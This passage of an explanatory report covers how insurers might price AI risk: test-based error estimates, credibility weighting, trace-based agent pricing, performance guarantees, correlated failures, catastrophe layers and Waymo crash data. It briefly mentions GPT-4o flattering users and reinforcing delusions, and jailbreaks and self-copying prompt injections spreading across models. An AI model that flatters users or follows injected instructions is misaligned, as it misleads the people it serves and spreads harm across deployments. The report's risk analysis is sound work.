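The premium is proportional to the reported error rate. Suppose the assessor reports one costly error in 20,000 conversations, half the true rate, perhaps because the test was too easy or because the firm being tested was paying for the test. The insurer then charges $75,000. Claims still average $96,000 a year before any accumulation loss, so the loss ratio is 128% instead of 64%, and the insurer loses $21,000 in an average year before expenses.

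A careful and honest assessor could make the same mistake, because measuring a rare failure takes a very large number of tests. Suppose the assessor tests 5,000 representative conversations and finds no costly errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 5,000. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than that. At that rate, a firm with 200,000 conversations a year would have 120 errors, and its premium should be $900,000.

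Five thousand trials is comparable to the 5,835 that ElevenLabs reported for its certification. A perfect score on that many trials can rule out a terrible system, but it barely helps an underwriter choose between two plausible error rates. A firm with one costly error per 10,000 conversations would have a 61% chance of completing 5,000 trials without an error, and a firm with half that error rate would have a 78% chance. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% takes about 960,000 trials, almost five times as many conversations as the firm has in a year.

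Someone also has to grade those conversations. If an automated grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, 5,000 trials will produce, on average, about five false alarms and half a real error. People can check the flagged answers, but this won't reveal errors the grader missed.

An assessor can get a better estimate by separating how often the agent is wrong from how often a wrong answer is costly. Suppose one answer in 200 is wrong and one wrong answer in 50 is costly, which again makes one costly error per 10,000 conversations. In 5,000 trials the assessor would find about 25 wrong answers, enough to estimate the rate of wrong answers to within about 40%. The share of wrong answers that become costly has to come from elsewhere, such as records of complaints or of similar mistakes by human staff. That share may be just as uncertain, but it depends more on how customers behave than on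 the AI, and insurers know more about customers.

### Blending tests with claims

After a year or so the insurer has some claims to compare with the test. Actuaries combine an initial estimate with later experience through credibility weighting:

New estimate = Z × rate in the claims + (1 − Z) × rate in the test

Z is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much the insurer relies on the claims. A common choice is Z = n ÷ (n + K), where n is the number of conversations the claims come from and K is the number of real conversations that would provide as much evidence as the test.

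Suppose the assessor tested 50,000 conversations and found five costly errors, or 1 in 10,000. In the first year, 200,000 real conversations led to 40 costly errors, or 2 in 10,000. If the underwriter thinks a test conversation is as informative as a real one, the test counts as 50,000 real conversations (K), and the first-year error rate gets a weight of 0.8 (Z). The new estimate is 1.8 in 10,000, and the premium rises from $150,000 to $270,000. An underwriter who thinks a test conversation is a tenth as informative as a real one would set K at 5,000 and charge about $296,000.

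A smaller firm with four costly errors in 20,000 conversations would also have twice the tested rate. But its Z would be 0.29, so the estimate would rise only to about 1.3 in 10,000. The caution makes sense because a firm that size with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would have four or more errors by chance in about one year out of seven. The larger firm would almost never have 40 errors by chance when the test predicted 20.

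Nuclear insurers once had a similar shortage of claims. *Nuclear Property Insurance*, an actuarial paper from before the industry had 20 years of experience, treats ordinary and very large losses separately. Ten years of ordinary losses receive full credibility, while very large losses receive only limited credibility, over 20 years where the records exist. The insurer multiplies its rate by

(actual ordinary losses + Z × actual large losses + (1 − Z) × expected large losses) ÷ total expected losses

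with every loss expressed as a share of premiums. Suppose an insurer expects ordinary losses of 40% and large losses of 20%. Ordinary losses turn out to be 30%, but one fire brings large losses to 100%. With full credibility for the fire, the insurer would more than double its rates. With a Z of 0.25, it would raise them by 17%. An AI insurer could do the same, letting claims quickly correct its estimate of small chatbot errors while a single enormous loss changes the premium much less.

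Credibility weighting works only if past claims describe the risk the insurer is about to cover. If a firm replaces its model halfway through the year, only claims from the second half bear directly on the new system. A firm that changes its model every few months may never build up enough relevant claims for Z to get close to 1. This is a good reason to expect AI insurers to keep relying on tests, even imprecise ones.

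### Pricing from an agent's logs

Another source of evidence is the log of what an agent did for its customers. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose pricing each episode (one task that an agent carries out for one customer) together with its trace, the record of the agent's messages and tool calls. They argue that insurers cannot set a price from the model's identity alone, because changing a database may be harmless in a test environment and very harmful at a bank.

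Their method has three steps. Software first sorts the agent's actions into types such as reading, writing, deleting, sending messages and moving money. It then scores each action for how hard it would be to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The irreversibility score multiplies all the others, so an action that only reads data adds no risk because there is nothing to reverse. Finally, the software scores the whole trace by combining the average score of all the actions with the average of the worst ones.

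The last step converts that score into money:

Expected claim = chance of a claim × attribution score × insurer's share × average loss between the deductible and the limit

Suppose an agent's log implies a 2% chance of a $60,000 loss. The deductible is $10,000, the insurer pays 90% of the rest, and the attribution score, which reflects how well the log ties the loss to the agent, is 0.9. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $50,000, or $810. Xu and colleagues then add a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Fixed rules produce all these numbers, so a customer or claims adjuster can check them.

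Xu and colleagues tried the method on 25,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 real traces of coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for everyone who used the same product differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per episode. Pricing from the traces reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. The overcharged customers left, resulting in adverse selection.

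The drop from $17,700 to $569 is much less impressive than it looks. Xu and colleagues had no insurer's claims histories for AI agents, so they calculated the "true" losses with their own rules and used the same rules to price from traces. If the rules are right, the result shows how much information a single price leaves out, but it does not test the rules. The method also priced each episode using the agent's actions in that episode, whereas an insurer quoting a premium in advance would have only earlier traces.

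Two other checks help a little. Human experts reviewed 300 of the economic labels and accepted 295, although Xu and colleagues say this does not confirm the size of the losses. Xu and colleagues also tested the risk score on 5,000 real coding traces, where it ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a neural network trained on the sequence of tools. They accept the lower accuracy because people can inspect their score. That is a reasonable choice for contract disputes, but 64% is a weak basis for large price differences.

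The results on prevention may be more useful. The largest losses in the experiments fell when the score triggered a review before the agent did something irreversible. Accurate premiums did not reduce them. On the real traces, such reviews cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They worked as well as a panel of AI reviewers but covered 18.8% of episodes, compared with the panel's 51.3%. These losses are modelled too, but the comparison depends less on their exact size.

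A review is worthwhile when its expected saving is greater than its cost. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, its expected loss is $50, so a $20 review is worthwhile if reviewers stop more than 40% of such losses. An insurer could use this rule to decide which reviews to require, instead of requiring human approval for every action.

An insurer with excellent estimates of average loss can still fail if it charges only for the average. Even with better information, the simulated insurer's premiums covered claims and administrative costs only 4.5% of the time when it added no charge for the worst losses. Adding the full charge raised that to 79.8%, but the higher premiums drove some buyers away.

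Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role, a fixed kind of task and restricted permissions. They show mathematically that the number of past episodes an insurer needs grows with the number of features in the traces. An agent that only handles refunds can do relatively few things, so its history helps predict its next task. A general-purpose agent's history is less useful because the agent may do something that appears nowhere in its logs.

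### Cover that pays when performance falls short

Munich Re's aiSure avoids some of these difficulties by insuring a performance measure. A company that sells an AI system promises its customer a certain level of accuracy. If the system falls short, the company owes compensation and the insurer covers it. A firm can also insure an AI system it uses itself. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the policies need "no legal liability element", so a firm can claim for losses caused by its own system without first being sued.

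Mixides (2026) reported on 27 February, in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, that Mosaic had begun selling cover built on aiSure, with initial limits of up to €15 million. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave examples of possible guarantees in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A property valuation might have to come within 10% of the sale price, a quality-control system find 95% of defects, and a fraud detector catch 98% of fraudulent transactions. The insurer writes the threshold into the policy and compares the system's predictions with the actual outcomes.

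Munich Re first examines how the client built the model, whether the training data were representative, and how the client monitors and updates the system. It then uses the model's past performance to estimate how likely it is to underperform. Emerj, a publication about AI in business, reports that Munich Re estimates the whole probability distribution of the performance measure and bases the guaranteed threshold on it. The quality of the model and the stability of its performance determine the premium.

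An insurer's expected payout depends on how much a system's detection rate varies from year to year, as well as on its average. Suppose a manufacturer's inspection system sees 10,000 defective parts a year and finds 96% of them on average. The insurer guarantees a detection rate of at least 95% and pays $500 for each missed part beyond the allowed 5%. If the annual rate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, it will fall below 95% in about one year out of six, and the expected payout is about $4,200 a year. If the standard deviation is two points, the expected payout is about $19,800, even though the average detection rate is the same. For the steadier system, lowering the guarantee to 94% reduces the expected payout to about $400.

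This detection rate is also fairly easy to measure. If a system misses about 5% of defects, a sample of 5,000 defective parts is enough to estimate that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent errors that cost little individually. A guarantee would work less well for the customer-service agent in the earlier example. If its owner promised no more than one costly error per 10,000 conversations, and the true rate was exactly that, the agent would still exceed the promised rate by chance in about 44% of years.

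The insurer also needs to know the right answers. A house's sale price eventually shows whether the valuation was accurate, but a fraud that nobody notices never appears in the record, so a fraud detector's measured success rate may be too high. Munich Re's example of a bank that values property with AI uses a different kind of trigger. The insurance covers losses from mistakes "that a human valuer would not have made". This matches the bank's concern, but someone has to decide what a human valuer would have done.

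Munich Re says aiSure can cover any type of model, including generative AI, but the product's record since 2018 is better evidence for systems whose predictions a client can check against outcomes. Bertram says the performance cover already has claims experience. Munich Re and Mosaic both sell this cover, so their confidence in it would be more convincing if they published the claims record.

### Discounts for good controls

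A discount is a simpler way to use an assessment, because the underwriter only has to decide how much a safeguard is worth. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely give up to 25% off for excellent security, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping reliable backups. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Trout and colleagues take that figure from Gudgel's history of insurance for American nuclear power plants, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023). On the $150,000 AI premium, a 25% discount would save $37,500 and a 40% discount $60,000.

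Both percentages are maximums, so they do not show how much a typical firm saves or how much safer the best firms are. A smaller discount can also reflect doubt about the assessment. If an assessor says that a safeguard halves expected losses, but the insurer gives that finding a credibility of 0.5, the right discount is 25%. Such doubt may partly explain the difference between cyber and nuclear discounts, since nuclear insurers rely on engineering reports, while cyber insurers often rely on what applicants say about themselves.

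In one Californian rate schedule that Romanosky and colleagues examined, the underwriter asks whether the applicant has a security policy and whether it reviews that policy every year. The insurer multiplies the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers are yes, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both are no. Two otherwise identical firms with a base premium of $10,000 could therefore pay $8,000 and $12,000 for the same cover. The insurer multiplies its factors together, so a second 20% discount would bring the total discount to 36%.

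*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses 26 pricing schemes filed in California to study what happens when applicants lie to get a discount. Larger discounts make lying more rewarding, but checking every applicant's statements costs the insurer too much. Many insurers therefore investigate after an incident. One refused to pay after finding that a policyholder had not installed security patches, which were no longer even available, despite stating otherwise on its application form.

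In the earlier example, a firm that falsely claims to have a safeguard saves $37,500. If the insurer finds out and refuses all of that year's claims, the firm loses an average of $96,000 in cover. Ignoring other penalties, the firm gains on average by lying unless the chance of being caught is above about 39%, or about 63% with a 40% discount. An AI insurer that wants to offer discounts as large as those in nuclear insurance needs a far more reliable way to verify safeguards than a questionnaire.

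Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to offer discounts as substantial as those in cyber and nuclear insurance, and larger ones for firms that give assessors deeper access. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists individually priced premiums among the tools insurers can use against moral hazard. Trout also reports critics' examples of insurers underpricing risk to win market share, so a discount may reflect competition for customers as much as evidence of safety.

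Public prices would help to show which it is, but they are hard to find for AI insurance. Munich Re says what determines its premiums but gives no rates, and the precedents that Trout and colleagues cite for discounts come from outside AI. An AI company considering a $40,000 assessment therefore has little public information on whether it would save that much on insurance. A 25% discount on the $150,000 premium in the example would save $37,500 in the first year, which is $2,500 less than the assessment costs.

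## Failures that hit many policyholders at once

The earlier premium calculation multiplied one firm's expected loss by an accumulation loading of 1.25 to cover the risk of a shared failure, raising it from $96,000 to $120,000. Whether that loading is high enough depends mostly on what the firm has in common with the insurer's other clients.

### The arithmetic of a shared failure

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year strays from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $3 million. Now suppose all the losses have a single cause, such as a flaw in a model that every policyholder uses. Expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1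 billion in the other. The standard deviation is about $100 million.

Most real portfolios lie somewhere in between. For n policyholders who each have a probability p of losing $1 million, the standard deviation in millions of dollars is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between any two policyholders' losses. It is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they always happen together.

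| Correlation | Standard deviation, 1,000 policyholders | Share of expected claims | Standard deviation, 10,000 policyholders | Share of expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.1 million | 31% | $10 million | 10% |
| 0.01 | $10.4 million | 104% | $100 million | 100% |
| 0.1 | $31.6 million | 316% | $315 million | 315% |
| 1 | $99.5 million | 995% | $995 million | 995% |

When losses are independent, an insurer that grows tenfold cuts its relative uncertainty by about two thirds. When losses have a correlation of only 0.01, the same growth reduces it very little, because new clients add more of the risk the insurer already has.

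Insurers hold capital so that they can pay claims in bad years. Regulators typically want enough to survive a once-in-200-years loss, according to Trout and colleagues. If losses are independent, that loss is about $19 million, or $9 million more than expected claims. If they share a single cause, it is $1 billion, or $990 million more. If investors want 8% a year on that extra capital, the insurer must add about $720 to each policy's expected loss of $10,000 in the first case and $79,200 in the second. These additions correspond to accumulation loadings of about 1.07 and 8.9. A loading of 1.25 would cover the return on about $31 million of capital.

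The 1-in-200 standard can also miss a shared failure completely. Suppose a failure that hits every policyholder has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and the other claims come from separate failures. Expected claims are still about $10 million, and the standard deviation is about $31 million. But the 1-in-200-year loss is $18 million, slightly less than if all losses were independent. An insurer that held only the required capital would meet the standard but still face a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of $1 billion in claims.

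An insurer's simplest protection is a low limit on each policy. If it can afford to lose $500 million to one cause, it can sell policies with a $50 million limit to only ten clients exposed to that cause, or policies with a $1 million limit to 500 of them.

### How much policyholders share

Three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so at least one of them accounts for more than a quarter. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services that AI agents run on. An insurer's exposure could be more or less concentrated than these shares of use, because one bank's payment agent may put more money at risk than a thousand chatbots that answer questions about opening hours.

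A provider can cause problems without an outage by changing a model. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Providers also retire models, which can change the risk for many businesses at once.

Trout and colleagues write that such failures do less damage because each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps when a model stops responding, since software can detect that and switch, but it helps much less when the model gives plausible wrong answers, because someone first has to notice them.

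Losses may not be independent even when policyholders use different AI providers. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes a report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that firms depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation means that apparently separate systems fail alike because they share data, design or decision logic. The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. The distinction is useful, but an underwriter cannot determine from interviews whether the correlation is 0.01 or 0.1.

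Trout and colleagues give examples of events that could cause losses across many AI providers' customers at once. Some jailbreaks work on many models, and some prompt injections can copy themselves from one agent to the next. So far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. A court ruling that expands liability for AI could increase claims against every deployer at once, whichever model it uses. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

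In 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. CSIS presents the outage as an example of what a defective AI model could do. CSIS also argues that AI risk differs from cyber risk because cyber losses stay within the IT systems of individual organisations, but the outage is a clear counterexample. Cyber insurers therefore already face the risk of many claims at once, and their market has grown despite it, though they pass about half their premiums to reinsurers, which Trout and colleagues call "astonishing".

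Reinsurance spreads a shared loss among more companies but does not make it smaller. If 20 insurers each pass half their AI risk to the same reinsurer, one failure produces 20 claims on that reinsurer. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports concern that AI exposures may build up in this way.

### The limits on offer

CSIS reported in September 2026 that two sellers of specialist AI policies, Armilla and AIUC, offer limits per policyholder of up to $25 million (Armilla) and $50 million (AIUC). OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million is much larger, but Anthropic's copyright settlement cost five times as much. By contrast, large companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for property and other well-understood risks.

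Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Aon would profit if insurers sold more cover, but his explanation is consistent with the arithmetic. An insurer that could easily pay one $300 million claim might not survive 1,000 claims of $1 million from the same cause, which would total $1 billion.

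Aon was still concerned a year later. It saw failures at major technology providers as a source of systemic losses for insurers, Visavadia (2026) reported on 13 November in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*. The Zurich report, published later that month, lists lower limits, rising premiums and new exclusions among the early warning signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable.

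OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and funds to cover its own losses. A captive can set money aside and buy reinsurance, but unless it passes the risk on, the parent company still bears the whole loss and the market gains no capacity.

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent coverage, so low limits on specialist policies also don't affect most of the accumulated exposure. According to an industry report covered in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*, one failure could produce claims under several kinds of policy at once. An insurer might cap its AI policies at $25 million and still owe far more under its cyber and professional liability policies. Some insurers exclude failures of model providers, but the exclusion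 only helps if they can prove where a failure began.

### What an assessment of one client leaves out

An assessor who tests one firm's system can estimate how often it fails, but not how often it fails at the same time as another firm's. Suppose two firms each have a 1% annual chance of a large loss. Both will have one in the same year about once in 10,000 years if their losses are independent, but about once in 100 years if the losses have the same cause. Separate assessments of the two firms might not show which case applies.

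An insurer can learn more by comparing clients. Suppose it gives the same 1,000 test questions to two firms' agents, and each gets 50 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both agents would miss only two or three of the same questions. If both miss 40 of the same questions, they probably share a weakness, even if the firms use different providers. This comparison would help an insurer detect the correlation that Zurich describes, but it can't reveal flaws that a provider introduces later.

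An assessor can also be a source of accumulation. Its mistakes partly cancel out if it overestimates some clients' error rates and underestimates others'. But if an insurer relies on one standard test that is too easy, it will undercharge all its clients at once. Having several assessors reduces this problem only if they use different methods.

An individual assessment is more informative about what happens after a shared failure. The assessor can record which model and cloud service the client uses, whether updates install automatically, and how long the client would take to notice bad outputs. The assessor can also switch off the model in a test to see whether the business keeps running. Zurich recommends that firms test this themselves, along with their ability to override AI decisions.

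### What catastrophe scenarios add

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate what a hurricane or earthquake would cost them across all their policies. For AI, they would describe an event, then work out which clients it would affect and how much each would lose.

Suppose 300 of an insurer's 1,000 clients use the same model for customer service, and a faulty update makes it approve refunds it should refuse. If 60% of those clients install updates automatically, the fault reaches 180 of them. Half notice within a day and lose $50,000 each, while the other half take a week and lose $500,000 each. Ignoring deductibles, the insurer owes $49.5 million. If all 180 noticed within a day, it would owe $9 million, so the insurer might do better to require daily checks on refunds than to lower its coverage limits.

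The insurer can also use the scenario to set the accumulation loading. If it expects such an event once in 50 years, it should add $3,300 a year to the premium of each client that uses the model, before any charge for capital. If it expects the event once in 500 years, it should add $330. Nobody knows which frequency is right, but the estimated loss is $49.5 million either way, and the insurer can use that figure to decide how many such clients to accept.

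Trout and colleagues want each scenario to include a precise definition of the event, an estimate of the largest probable loss, and the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. Each scenario should also show how the failure spreads and how much of the insurer's capital it would use up. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have produced scenarios like this for cyber attacks. AI scenarios lack basic data. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same providers, cloud services or tools.

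They offer nuclear power as evidence that insurers can estimate how often rare disasters happen. Nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while a government report from the same period gave an estimate of one in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. This comparison comes from an earlier paper by Trout. The precedent may not carry over well to AI, because nuclear insurers had engineers who inspected each plant, and a reactor's design does not change every few months.

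Scenarios are least useful for failures that nobody has imagined. Large numbers of AI agents could interact in ways their developers did not expect, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time. The Zurich report has a separate category for systemic risks whose scale and causes are almost impossible to determine in advance, and says that covering especially large losses of this kind may require public money.

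### Layers for extreme losses

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. They consider a risk above roughly $50 billion almost uninsurable in conventional private markets. They and CSIS favour dividing the largest losses into layers, as the United States does for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

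According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If an accident caused $20 billion of damage, the government would pay about $6.5 billion. The industry pays its share only after an accident, through a charge on every operator. With roughly 100 reactors in the country, the full $13 billion comes to about $130 million per reactor.

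An AI scheme would have far fewer contributors. If five leading AI companies split a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion, perhaps just when the failure has damaged all their businesses. CSIS describes an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It says the order of the layers is more important than the exact figures, but the size of the pool still matters if the companies cannot pay their shares.

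The industry layer could be organised as a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual for American nuclear operators, which have reason to watch one another because they share the losses. In 2025 Trout argued for a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major AI developers against catastrophes, with a government mandate to bring it about. The members would know more about AI than an ordinary insurer does, but they would also be fierce competitors and might be reluctant to let rivals inspect their models.

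Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes making the leading AI companies liable for one another. If one caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest, with the riskier firms paying more. Friedman expects this to encourage firms to monitor each other and perhaps form mutuals. The paper suggests estimating riskiness from figures such as computing power and AI revenue, which are easy to measure but mainly reflect a company's size. A large, careful company could pay more than a small, reckless one, and would save nothing by becoming more careful. A better formula would need assessments of the companies' safety.

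Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. An insurer might raise $500 million and pay the investors a high rate of interest. If a defined catastrophe happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. The money is in a trust from the start, so the insurer need not worry about whether investors can pay, but this makes the cover expensive. Such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some researchers hope bond prices would show how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, since investors know much less than AI companies do and would need someone to assess the risk for them.

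### Government backstops and careful pricing

Governments have usually stepped in after private cover disappeared. The United Kingdom set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. American insurers mispriced terrorism risk before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and excluded it afterwards. Some construction projects then stopped because their loans required insurance that developers could no longer buy. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which committed the federal government to paying part of the largest losses. Supporters of a government backstop for AI risks want it in place before any similar withdrawal of private cover.

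Nuclear power is an awkward model for this, as CSIS acknowledges. A nuclear accident happens at a known site under a single regulator, whereas a defective AI model could cause losses at thousands of firms in different industries. Someone would have to decide whether those losses belonged to one event. Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack before settling in January 2024. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be, and who certifies it.

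The main objection is that insurers and AI companies will take less care if the government pays for the worst losses. Suppose a shared failure has a 1% annual chance of causing $1 billion of losses, and insurers pay only the first $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year, of which insurers bear $1 million. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of failure would reduce the total expected loss by $5 million a year, but the insurers' share by only $500,000. Insurers would have little reason to pay for it or to offer discounts to clients that did. Those competing on price could also leave the government's 90% of the expected loss out of their premiums.

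Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear model because the industry pays a large share before the government does. CSIS is less consistent, calling for a backstop in the style of the terrorism act in its key judgments but preferring the nuclear model in its detailed recommendation. The nuclear model would reduce the subsidy and moral hazard but not eliminate them, because taxpayers would still cover losses above the industry's share.

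CSIS also says that a backstop would cost nothing if Abraham and Sharkey are right and private insurance develops on its own, because it would never pay out. But the promise of a payout can weaken incentives even if none is ever made. CSIS has a better argument for preparing the scheme now and waiting for loss data before putting it into effect, since without data nobody can judge where the government's layer should begin.

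The problem would remain without a backstop, because AI companies may expect a rescue after a catastrophe even without a legal guarantee, which economists call charity hazard. Trout and colleagues argue that governments cannot credibly promise to let critical industries fail. A formal scheme at least lets the government set safety requirements and charge for its promise. In the example, a fair charge for the government's layer would be $9 million a year. If halving the risk cut that charge to $4.5 million, the $2 million safeguard would pay for itself.

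To set that charge, the government would have to estimate the risk of the same rare, shared failures that insurers struggle to price. Trout and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit, but a fee for covering rare disasters can be too low for decades before anyone notices. The government has some information that insurers lack, including results from classified tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Trout and colleagues suggest giving insurers summary scores from those tests, which private assessors could not produce.

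## How driverless cars are priced from crash and claims records

Driving is the use of AI with the most loss data, because car crashes are frequent and insurers have counted them for decades. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the longest driverless record. Its taxis operate at Level 4 on the engineers' standard scale of automation, which means they need no supervision under set conditions. A Level 2 system also steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over.

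### Claims over 25 million driverless miles

In December 2024, Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. A liability claim is a demand by someone else for compensation, so it is close to what an insurer pays for. According to Waymo (2024), the human baseline was Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The team also made a second baseline from newer cars with modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results against both baselines.

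| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78% to 95% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72% to 99% | 90% |

These intervals are calculated from the claim counts alone, assuming that claims are independent. They are wide because there were only two injury claims, but even the smallest reduction in each interval is large.

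The study measures how often claims happen, but an insurer also needs to know how much they cost. Suppose a property claim costs $5,000 on average and an injury claim $25,000. Claims would cost about 4.1 cents a mile for human drivers and about 0.4 cents for Waymo. If both of Waymo's true claim rates were at the top of their intervals, Waymo's figure would be about 1 cent. But one $3 million injury award would have raised Waymo's cost per mile to three times the human figure. The human average already includes such awards, spread over billions of miles, while Waymo's 25 million miles are too few to show how often it will face one.

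Waymo benefits from a good result. Swiss Re has a reason to want an accurate one, because a reinsurer that underestimated the risk would charge too little, but it may also want business from companies that run driverless cars.

### The later record and an outside check

Waymo has since published an analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. This analysis provides more evidence about expensive claims than the Swiss Re study could.

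The injury benchmark starts from police reports, and Waymo raises it to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the adjustment accounts for only part of the reduction.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases in which a person was driving, which left 736 crashes. Many were trivial, because the rules then required companies to report almost any contact, so they read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or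 "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos.

Teoh and colleagues found that, over 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower. They counted 64 crashes, including 39 rated only "maybe" in the judgment about police reports. Counting just the 25 clear cases would have produced a reduction of 88%.

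Teoh and Kidd's study is independent of Waymo in its method but less so in its data, since Waymo wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. They had also worked with Waymo and Swiss Re researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. Companies do have a reason to report honestly, because federal regulators took action against Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, for not fully reporting a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

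The two analyses differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo also gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's approach probably compares drivers more fairly, but an insurer that applied its 90% reduction for the city to a premium based on the wider area would charge too little.

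Streetsblog (2026), a news site critical of car traffic, objected that human drivers are far too low a standard for comparison. Teoh and colleagues similarly note that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. This is a good objection to calling the cars "safe", but a weaker one to using the figures in insurance, because existing premiums have to cover those drivers too.

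Empty cars are a bigger problem for pricing. In California, Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In the IIHS sample, 6 of 31 crashes with an empty Waymo involved an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of 33 when someone was inside. If every car had been occupied and this pattern had held, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. An insurer should therefore expect more injury claims per mile if Waymo fills its cars.

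None of this evidence applies to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco. Human Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles and driverless Waymos had 14.1, but Cruise's driverless cars had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 in its later service. An insurer that charged the same price for all driverless cars would have badly undercharged Cruise.

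### What the street record leaves out

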